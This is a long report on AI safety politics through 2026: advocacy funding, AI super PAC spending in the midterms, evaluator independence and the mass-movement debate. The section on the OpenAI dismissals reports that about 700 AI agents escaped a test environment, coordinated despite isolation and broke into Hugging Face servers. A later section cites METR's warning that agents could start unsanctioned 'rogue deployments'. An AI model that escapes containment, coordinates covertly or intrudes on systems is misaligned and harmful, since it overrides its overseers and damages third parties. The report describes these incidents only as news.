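The Center for AI Policy opened in Washington in 2023 to lobby for laws strong enough to reduce the risk of human extinction. It drafted a licensing system under which independent auditors would evaluate the most powerful models and officials would have emergency powers. Its staff held 406 meetings with congressional aides in two years. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, but Congress did not pass the licensing system. A former staff member admitted that the group did not really know what difference it had made. It ran out of money and closed in 2025.

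Green-Lowe, its executive director, then published a series of essays criticising the community's funders. He argued that AI companies gain most of the profit from releasing a product early but bear little of the cost if it harms other people. In his view, laws can change those incentives but more research will not. Yet he counted about three researchers for every advocate working on American AI policy. He listed eleven proposals from academics, some of them years old, that nobody had turned into detailed legislation. By his estimate, the average congressional aide has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so someone has to bring them a finished proposal.

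He blamed the funders' own backgrounds for the imbalance. He examined the public biographies of staff at five leading grantmakers and found one clear expert in political advocacy. He counted five borderline cases as half an expert each and ten people with slight experience as 0.15 of an expert each, which brought the total to five. He counted 19 researchers by a similar method, or nearly four for every political expert.

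The weights are rough, and the count doesn't prove his explanation, since organisations that value research will naturally hire researchers. Green-Lowe had also just lost his job because funders had turned him down. Still, the shortage of political experience was real, and some funders acted on it. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, and another grantmaker, Longview Philanthropy, advertised for an AI policy expert that June.

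The funders had good reasons to be cautious. People familiar with their decisions said the Center for AI Policy's own failings mattered more than any prejudice against advocacy. It had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable jobs and lost two founding members in disagreements about its direction. Bad advocacy can also do more harm than bad research, for example by making a cause partisan or locking in a poor law. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy saw no consensus even on whether faster AI progress was good or bad, and in 2023 he supported some policies only tentatively.

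Tax law made the imbalance worse, as it had for the atomic scientists. Individual donors cannot deduct gifts to lobbying nonprofits, and many foundations and company matching schemes cannot give to them.

The grantmakers did fund some advocacy. Open Philanthropy recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies on many AI issues, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported Green-Lowe's group and others. But the former staff member's best guess was that advocacy received only about $20 million of the roughly $800 million that donors spent each year on AI safety, or 2.5%. The true share could be from 1% to 15%, because many grants are private. By comparison, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, though much of that had nothing to do with AI.

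The funders were probably justified in dropping one troubled organisation. Their general caution about advocacy is harder to defend, because companies were already lobbying hard and AI would become a political issue whether or not safety advocates took part. The risk of clumsy advocacy is a reason to train and hire better advocates, but the community had more than ten training programmes for researchers and none for people who wanted to go directly into advocacy.

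### How much political capacity did the community have by the end of 2025?

Access was the strongest part of the movement's political capacity. Fellows worked in important offices, and well-known scientists could get a hearing in Congress. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023. But only about three would push for safety even if doing so hurt them. Access could also be lost. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI in 2023. A year later, after IBM, Meta and others had begun to lobby against strict rules, he said he would need to know exactly what harm a law was meant to prevent.

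Advocates' political skill had improved most. In California, they had learned to build a bill around the governor's stated concerns and to decide what they could give up. However, most people doing this work had at least ten years' experience, and newcomers had few ways to learn it.

The community's many organisations disagreed about policy, and nobody could commit them to a common position. MIRI wanted a worldwide halt to advanced AI development, while the groups behind California's SB 53 had settled for requiring developers to publish safety plans. Most of the money came from a few grantmakers, so an organisation could close if two or three of them lost confidence in it.

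The AI safety community's allies included unions, child-safety groups and, on some bills, Anthropic. These allies had proved their value in the fight over preemption, but the community had been slow to seek them out. Many members had feared that campaigning on jobs or surveillance would push extinction risk off the agenda, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

Leverage was the weakest part of AI safety groups' political capacity. They could inform legislators but could do little to those who ignored them. Their opponents had much more leverage. Backers of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that campaigns against state AI laws, included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network was part of a 2025 lobbying drive that, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI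 fight*, included super PACs with $100 million and advertising campaigns costing millions. Supporters of AI safety were only beginning to raise election money.

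## What did AI safety's money and organising achieve in the 2026 elections?

In 2026 supporters of AI safety tried to gain leverage over legislators by spending on elections, and they outspent the industry's super PACs on federal candidates. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and strong AI laws became more likely, but it is hard to show that AI safety money contributed to either outcome.

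### Who spent the money

Leading the Future, the largest industry network, launched in August 2025. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the politics of AI. The network wants one national AI law that would preempt state rules. It copied its method from the cryptocurrency industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as collecting a huge fund, then punishing candidates who want strict rules and helping possible allies in both parties.

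Leading the Future had one super PAC for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. Its ads often had little to do with AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) describes a Think Big ad that recommended a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and another ad in Texas that praised a Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

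Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. It wants binding rules for the companies building the most advanced AI, and it backed candidates from both parties because it thinks such rules will last only if both parties support them. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's lobbying nonprofit, Public First Action, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. The network's super PACs therefore needed other donors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, and some of the company's researchers also contributed. Anthropic's gift could still help the campaigns indirectly by paying for work that other donors would otherwise have had to fund.

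The Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together mostly campaigned against candidates. AI company employees, along with teachers' and professors' unions, funded the Guardrails Alliance. Rob Flaherty, who had worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy led Tomorrow Together. Gage classes both groups as populist because they object less to the technology than to the people who control it. Most tallies of election money still include them on the "pro-safety" side, so their victories can look like the AI safety community's own.

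### Why the totals differ

Published totals range from $72 million to $250 million because they count different things.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $44.4 million and $27.9 million | Spending for or against federal candidates by 6 November: safety and populist groups, then industry groups |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats, in a separate count |
| Over $63 million | The Public First network's own figure for its spending |
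| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors on both sides by late September |
| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together |

The first pair of figures comes from a tracker that uses Federal Election Commission filings (Transformer, *About This Tracker*). Public First's own figure is at least $18 million higher than the tracker's total for the whole safety side, even though that total also includes the populist groups. Public First was probably counting spending on staff, polling and issue advertisements. It may also have counted state races, where AI super PACs were active too (Jenkins, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). Anthropic's $40 million could more than account for the gap, since none of it should appear in the tracker.

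The $79 million and $250 million figures both come from the writer Molly White and are consistent with each other. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the cryptocurrency industry's share of the $250 million at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI. The $180 million figure, from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), is the total that donors gave, and groups had not spent all of it.

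*Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that Leading the Future had raised more than $140 million by October. Yet the tracker found only $27.9 million of spending on the entire industry side, and the network finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Some of the $140 million may have been promises, and some probably went on state races and general advertising. So the safety side spent more on federal candidates, but it did not necessarily have more money.

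Super PACs had to file post-election reports by 3 December. These reports are more useful for finding out who donated late and how much money was left over than for checking the totals above, because super PACs must report large sums spent on a candidate within a day or two.

### The fight over Alex Bores

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a Manhattan district so Democratic that the June primary would almost certainly decide the seat. Leading the Future attacked him early, warning in one ad that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to the public radio station WYSU (2026).

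*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of everything they spent on primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

Public First spent nearly twice as much as its opponent and lost. The result was not much of a victory for Leading the Future either, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. In *The Flood*, a July essay, Leicht points out that Lasher had been the expected nominee from the start, and argues that neither side could convincingly explain what its money had achieved. Leicht also thought the fight had scared other candidates away from the subject, since taking a position on AI might attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

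Public First's defenders could reply that abandoning Bores would have been worse. If Leading the Future had beaten him without facing opposition, every state legislator with an AI bill would have noticed. That is a good argument for defending him, but it doesn't show that $15 million was the right amount.

### Who won in November

After the primaries, the two big networks became cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The table lists the main results.

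| Network | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (Florida 25), and candidates in safe seats | Darline Graham (South Carolina, Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana 1), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina 1) |
| Public First's Democrats | Manny Rutinel (Colorado 8), Brian Poindexter (Ohio 7), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania 7), Scott Wiener (California 11) | Alex Bores (New York 12, primary) |
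| Public First's Republicans | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska, Senate) | Carlos De La Cruz (Texas 35), Rhett Marques (Alabama 2), Scott Singer (Florida 25), Alex Mealer (Texas 9) |

Public First reported that 10 of the 17 candidates it backed had won. Wiener may be the most useful of the winners to the AI safety community. He wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and will now sit in the House of Representatives.

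Leading the Future's biggest defeat was in South Carolina, where estimates of its spending range from $3.2 million in federal filings to $4.8 million in press reports. The candidate it backed lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Gage writes that the network lost every competitive general-election race it entered, but that is true only if you exclude Florida's 25th district, where the Democrat it backed beat the Republican backed by Public First.

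Every candidate the populist groups targeted lost. Tomorrow Together had six targets and the Guardrails Alliance had five. This is usually summarised as 11 out of 11, but both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they had ten targets between them.

### Did the money change any results?

Nine of those ten targets were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats. One was Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas, a state that had last elected a Democrat to the Senate in 1932, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). That run ended for reasons much larger than one group's advertising. In Ohio, Husted lost to Sherrod Brown, a well-known former senator, although cryptocurrency groups had spent $64 million on Husted's side.

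A candidate's party also predicts Public First's results better than the group's spending does. Every Democrat it backed in the general-election contests listed above won, and four of its five Republicans lost. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that Public First spent $960,000 to help Marques through his primary in Alabama, and that he then lost in a district the state had redrawn to favour Republicans. Ricketts, the Republican who won, owed little to Public First. It spent $263,000 on his primary, while a cryptocurrency network spent about $13.5 million against his opponent in the general election.

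Safe seats also distort the record. The cryptocurrency industry's main network, Fairshake, advertised a success rate of about 92%. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 that were competitive. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. A group can raise its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who would win anyway, and those winners may still be grateful. A victory is therefore not evidence that the money produced it, as was also true of the Senate candidates whom Leo Szilard's fund supported in 1962.

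To isolate the money's effect, a researcher would have to compare targeted candidates with similar untargeted ones, adjusting for each district's past voting, the national swing and everyone else's spending. Suppose Democrats gained eight points in competitive districts without AI money and nine points where a group had attacked the Republican. The money might have caused the extra point, or the group might have picked Republicans who were already vulnerable.

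Ten targets are too few to detect the effect in this example. If similar districts typically differ by four points for local reasons, the average of ten would be uncertain by about 1.3 points in either direction, which is more than the effect itself. A group could test its ads by showing them in randomly chosen neighbourhoods and comparing the votes precinct by precinct. Campaigns have little reason to publish such a test, because their donors might learn that the ads did nothing.

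The national swing from Republicans to Democrats can't explain one result. In Los Angeles, the Guardrails Alliance opposed Representative Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future, and he lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist. A shift to the left among Democrats could explain his loss, though, so even this case only suggests that the group's opposition made a difference.

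Polls differ widely on how much voters cared about AI. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% of respondents named AI or data centres when a New York Times/Siena poll asked them to give the most important issue in their own words. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Both results can be right, because voters can consider an issue major without ranking it first, and people readily agree that a subject matters once a pollster has mentioned it. AI probably added to voters' worries about jobs, prices and corruption without deciding many votes by itself.

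### The votes against data centres

Voters took a much clearer position on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI, and went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The measures were in ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio, and the industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a news report that Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, set conditions for large operators seeking tax breaks.

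These votes are strong evidence of public anger, but they were not votes for AI safety. People who oppose a data centre often worry about their electricity bills, water supply or view. A company could satisfy many of them by paying for its own power or building elsewhere, without making its models any safer. AI safety groups mostly want testing, audits and limits on dangerous models, none of which was on these ballots.

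The two causes overlap in one respect. Training advanced AI takes enormous amounts of computing, so enough local bans would slow it down. Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the data-centre capacity planned in the United States. Bans might please people who want a general slowdown, but they would restrict careful and careless developers alike, and companies could build abroad. Safety groups that treat the 40 votes as their own mandate may also lose their new allies once the local project is cancelled.

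### What has changed so far

The clearest change is that the industry's donors became less willing to give, and it began before the election. Brockman decided in September not to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, telling staff it had become "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Curi reports that he did so after pressure from technology workers. The network's filings show no new donations between July and September, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Meta also took back $25 million of the $65 million it had set aside for the midterms, according to *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026).

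Brockman's decision to stop giving is better evidence for the power of organising than any of the election results, because employees had pressed him to stop. He may have had other reasons, and the network says it will return for the 2028 election.

Legislators have had less time to change, since the new Congress does not meet until January 2027. During the campaign, Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against technology companies or data centres, rather than avoiding the subject as Leicht had feared candidates would. Representative Greg Casar of Texas has promised to summon the heads of AI companies to hearings. On 1 December Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts argued that voters had backed limits on AI and that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver them (Trahan, 2026, in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*).

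Trahan's earlier experience shows how hard the safety groups were willing to bargain. In June, she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft bill that would have turned the strongest state AI laws into federal law and preempted many others. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is connected to Public First, ran ads against Trahan. Leicht, who liked the draft, thought such attacks would discourage other politicians from seeking a compromise. The safety groups were betting that public concern would grow and bring them a better offer.

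The election has made that bet look sensible. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) predicts that in early 2027 Congress will pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act, Trahan and Obernolte's current proposal. The stronger bill might require the government to test and approve the most powerful models, and might preempt fewer state laws. Hashim wants tougher rules, and there are good reasons to think the forecast is optimistic.

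On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might reach 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. Even then, they would need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. If President Trump vetoed it, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override the veto. In September Trump called opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). Hashim thinks the defeat could change Trump's mind, but nothing Trump has done since then proves that it has.

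Democrats also disagree about what they want. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, describe progressives who favour data-centre moratoria and worker protections, business-friendly members who prefer milder versions of these policies, and others who would start with California's current disclosure rules. Only one group has adopted the AI safety lobby's main requests, such as independent audits of advanced models. A party insider told them, "There is no plan." A large Democratic majority could therefore spend its first year on children's use of chatbots and electricity prices, which more voters understand.

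The loss of Republican allies may be the AI safety community's most serious setback from the election. Public First tried to build support for the cause in both parties, but it gained several Democratic champions and hardly any Republican ones. Tomorrow Together and the Guardrails Alliance want Democrats to become the party that stands up to the AI industry. That may be a good strategy for Democrats, but it makes the Republican votes that any law will need before 2029 harder to win.

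Voters are not yet divided in this way. In a September poll, 17% of Trump's voters and the same share of Harris's thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. A Republican senator who supported strict rules would have plenty of constituents who agreed, and after November would have less reason to fear Leading the Future's spending.

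## Can AI safety researchers be trusted while AI companies pay them?

Anthropic was a large donor to one of the networks that campaigned for stricter AI laws in 2026. AI companies also employ many of the researchers who warn about AI, and control the models that most of the others study. Critics have accused the field of playing down dangers to keep jobs and access to models, and also of exaggerating them because alarm attracts donors and makes the products sound powerful.

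### How the field depends on AI companies

Salaries are the most direct tie between safety researchers and AI companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff is roughly five times what the average computer science doctoral student receives. Company researchers also need permission to publish. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for unflattering implications, and said this affected which projects people took on. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so its criticism comes from a publication friendly to the field.

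Nonprofits avoid this review but still need access to the companies' models. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI, says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it does use "significant free tokens", the units in which companies sell the use of their models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that tokens worth millions of dollars are a form of payment. METR also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, but its rule used to be looser. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an undated post in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR would take such gifts if they made up less than half its funding and none came from senior decision-makers.

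Some of the ties are through donors. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges reports METR has mostly cut its ties with Coefficient, but received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

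Evaluation contracts are newer. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic will pay Accenture, although it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

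### Does safety advocacy help established companies?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets rules or regulators to serve its own interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. In a September post on X, Bass (2026) extended the charge to evaluators. He argued that METR and the groups that publicise AI's dangers rely on donors whose wealth includes Anthropic shares, so they all gain as the company grows.

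Established companies have mostly opposed strict rules, which they should have supported if the rules protected them from rivals. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, although its cost threshold would have exempted most start-ups, and OpenAI's president helped fund the campaign against the RAISE Act's sponsor.

Anthropic's behaviour fits the charge of self-interest better. It came round to SB 1047 only after winning amendments. It supported SB 53, which required little new work from it because it already published the kind of safety plans the law requires, and which could inconvenience any large rival that didn't. But a rule can be sensible even if a company supports it out of self-interest, and SB 53 does little to keep small competitors out because its main duties fall on very large companies.

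Licensing would be more likely to favour large companies, since they could easily obtain permission that a start-up might have to wait for. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested licences to senators in May 2023, but Congress did not adopt them. The capture charge is therefore a reasonable warning about some proposals but a poor description of the state laws that passed. It also can't settle whether the danger is real, since a company can profit from an accurate warning.

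### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) after six days at OpenAI. About 700 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to coordinate, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

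On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information was involved.

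Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep advanced AI monitorable, and according to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also warned that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals were discouraging open disagreement.

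Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three disclosed. A company may have good reason to dismiss people who leak secrets, and evaluators promise to protect secrets too. But an evaluator with six days on site relies on employees to explain where to look. If employees don't know which conversations could get them fired, many will say as little as possible, even if OpenAI's account is accurate. The rules OpenAI published for outside assessors in November do at least cover discussions with employees.

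### What evaluators can see and publish

Evaluators' terms have improved since METR's early work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* warns against thinking that METR had "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. METR did all of that work under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies.

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. The companies could not veto the public report, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but METR lists several limits on its independence. Any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out. Companies could redact their own confidential information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR challenged few redactions because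 it needs good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main findings, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

These are serious concessions, and outsiders know about them mainly because METR published them. The report was not especially favorable to the companies, either. METR concluded that AI agents inside them could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

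METR usually handles redactions by reading the full text and telling the public whether the missing parts matter. For one review of an Anthropic risk report, it saw five passages that the public version omitted. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had taken out, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions, a claim readers cannot check for themselves.

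In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Altman promised employee-level access too, but OpenAI's first agreements are narrower. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, got a six-week pilot, and a team of six from Apollo Research got four months with "scoped rules of access". Apollo writes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. Safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat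 Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but points out that nobody forced OpenAI to let the evaluators in.

The evaluators have also written a standard for their own independence, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found that it covers evaluators' current jobs with the company or a direct competitor, but not recent or prospective ones. In one METR assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was discussing a job with the company, but "No" was still the correct answer under simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks anyway, but the standard should have required it to. The journal PNAS, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

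### Publishing outside peer review

AI safety researchers often skip peer review, in which independent experts examine a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Instead, they post their work on their own websites, on LessWrong or as preprints, which are papers released before review. Transformer reports that some researchers who study language software say newcomers from AI safety rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with established conferences. It also reports that other critics compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with ape-language research from fifty years ago. These critics fear that a close-knit group that expects rogue AI will read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

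The usual reply is that journals are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, by which time a finding about the newest models may be out of date. Preprints are also normal throughout machine learning, and reviewers are so overworked that some have ChatGPT write their reviews.

The slowness of journals is a good reason to publish before review, but not to avoid review altogether. Researchers also have other reasons for avoiding it. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they stayed away from the usual venues, they tended to say that everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were busy and nobody wanted to. Peer review would not solve the problem of redactions, because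 a journal's reviewers couldn't see the missing evidence either. The American Physical Society's study of beam weapons benefited most from a hostile expert with access to secret information, who found a real error after publication.

### Possible remedies

Earlier groups depended on outsiders in different ways. The military funded many physicists, and the government could end their careers by withdrawing a security clearance. Biologists relied on grants from NIH, which also wrote their safety rules but wanted the research to continue as much as they did. Cryptographers needed software companies mainly as allies, and both wanted the government to leave encryption alone. AI safety researchers are most like the physicists, because a company can cut off access to the AI systems they study. But many of them want the government to restrict the companies that employ them or give them access, so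 disagreeing with those companies is part of their work.

Public funding would make safety researchers less dependent on AI companies. METR already receives money from Britain's AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. Publicly funded researchers would still face political pressure, as Nixon showed when he abolished his science advisers' committee. Companies could instead pay into a common fund, so that none of them hired its own examiner.

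Money doesn't solve the problem of access. Gyges points out that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, a power banks don't have over government supervisors. A legal right of entry would fix this, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides one. METR also has only about 35 employees to watch a company with thousands.

Whistleblower law could protect the employees evaluators rely on. SB 53 covers certain employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. It does not list private evaluators as recipients, so it probably would not cover a conversation like Korbak's with METR. Legislators could add approved evaluators to the list, with rules about trade secrets so that companies and staff know what is allowed.

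Stricter rules on conflicts of interest would be cheaper. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let an expert with a relevant commercial tie discuss a recommendation but not vote on it. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. That is a fair argument against banning everyone with a past connection, but the rules could still require evaluators to disclose recent company jobs and job offers, and exclude those who have them from the final judgement.

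Separate advocacy organisations would let evaluators stay out of election fights, as scientific societies tried to do. But few critics will be convinced by the separation while the same donors fund both the advocates and the evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, asks whether anyone would trust a "Cleaner Futures" institute that shared its donors and staff with oil companies. Finding new donors would address this concern better than creating new organisations.

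### Do people believe AI safety researchers?

METR reported that in February and March, AI agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments. In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. This gives METR's claim some support, although METR was assessing AI that companies used for their own work. METR also had reasons to avoid embarrassing OpenAI, which makes its earlier warning more credible. But many of the field's larger claims are about AI systems that do not exist yet.

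Officials consult evaluators but don't all trust them. European and British agencies work with METR, and Hobbhahn has testified to the US Senate, but some White House officials and AI executives told Curi that the evaluators were too close to the leading companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation soon afterwards. METR said he joined after the investigation had ended, but that will not satisfy people who already doubted METR's independence. OpenAI invited METR back in November, but an invitation from a company under scrutiny is weak evidence of trust, since critics say the companies choose evaluators they find comfortable.

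Academics have become more willing to listen to AI safety researchers. Krueger says that until quite recently most of his colleagues regarded the field as "very fringe", while Naomi Saphra of Harvard now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. Critics of research on AI scheming want more careful studies because they take the risk seriously. METR's harshest critics have mostly attacked its independence rather than its measurements, and Gyges praises its "professionalism and candor". But few specialists outside the companies can repeat METR's tests on unreleased models, so outsiders have had little chance to find its mistakes.

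## Should AI safety build a mass movement or work through experts?

Fellows, evaluators and expert witnesses can inform officials but can't make them act. Some AI safety advocates therefore want a mass movement whose members would vote, protest and put pressure on companies. Others think a movement would ruin the field's reputation for expertise. The campaign group ControlAI thinks both sides have skipped the step of telling lawmakers about the danger, since most have never heard of it.

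### The case against a movement

Leicht's September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argues that people join movements for simple demands and often see any change in those demands as betrayal. AI safety proposals have to change because the technology does. A movement formed in 2023 around pausing AI development at the level of GPT-4 would now be asking for something unworkable. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling. Members of an AI safety movement would have no shared way to judge a new demand, because nobody can observe whether the risk of extinction is falling.

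Leicht also expects neighbouring causes to take over the movement. Few people would march about losing control of AI, so organisers would recruit people angry about jobs, the environment or technology companies. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with laws that did nothing about dangerous models.

Leicht thinks a mass movement would hurt the experts too. When the Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws in 2025, senators believed the public opposition was genuine. If AI safety donors had paid to organise it, the other side could have dismissed it as fake. Radical protesters sometimes help moderates, but only when politicians can tell the two apart, which is hard if they share funders. Leicht prefers narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as Encode, which combines youth advocacy with support for laws against child abuse images.

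Local votes against data centres support his warning about neighbouring causes, since voters rejected the buildings without asking for safer models. His argument about funding is less convincing, because quiet expert work attracts the same accusation. Critics attacked the congressional fellowships over their donors in 2023, when hardly any movement existed. Narrow groups would face the accusation too. If AI safety donors funded an artists' copyright campaign, opponents could trace the money, and the campaign might look more deceptive than an open one about extinction.

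### The case for a movement

PauseAI, a protest group with branches in the United States and Britain, wants governments to pause the development of the most advanced AI. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* explains why PauseAI's organisers and others doubt that experts' access to policymakers is enough. President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, and by late 2025 the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act. Companies were also spending heavily on lobbying and elections. After SB 1047 failed, some advocates concluded that moderation had gained them little, since the industry had fought even a compromise.

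Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the campaign against the British slave trade, which combined lobbying in Parliament with growing public support. Like AI, the trade was deeply embedded in the economy. But Parliament didn't ban the trade until 1807, 20 years after the campaign's main committee formed, and took about 30 more to abolish slavery itself. That is too slow for people who expect dangerous AI within a few years.

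The movement is also still small. A March 2026 protest in San Francisco drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks larger protests will have to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. In a 2025 poll, extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. Supporters of a coalition conclude that extinction risk needs allies to get into a bill at all, while Leicht expects those allies to drop it. Both could be right, because a coalition can get a bill started and then trade away the clauses on extreme risks.

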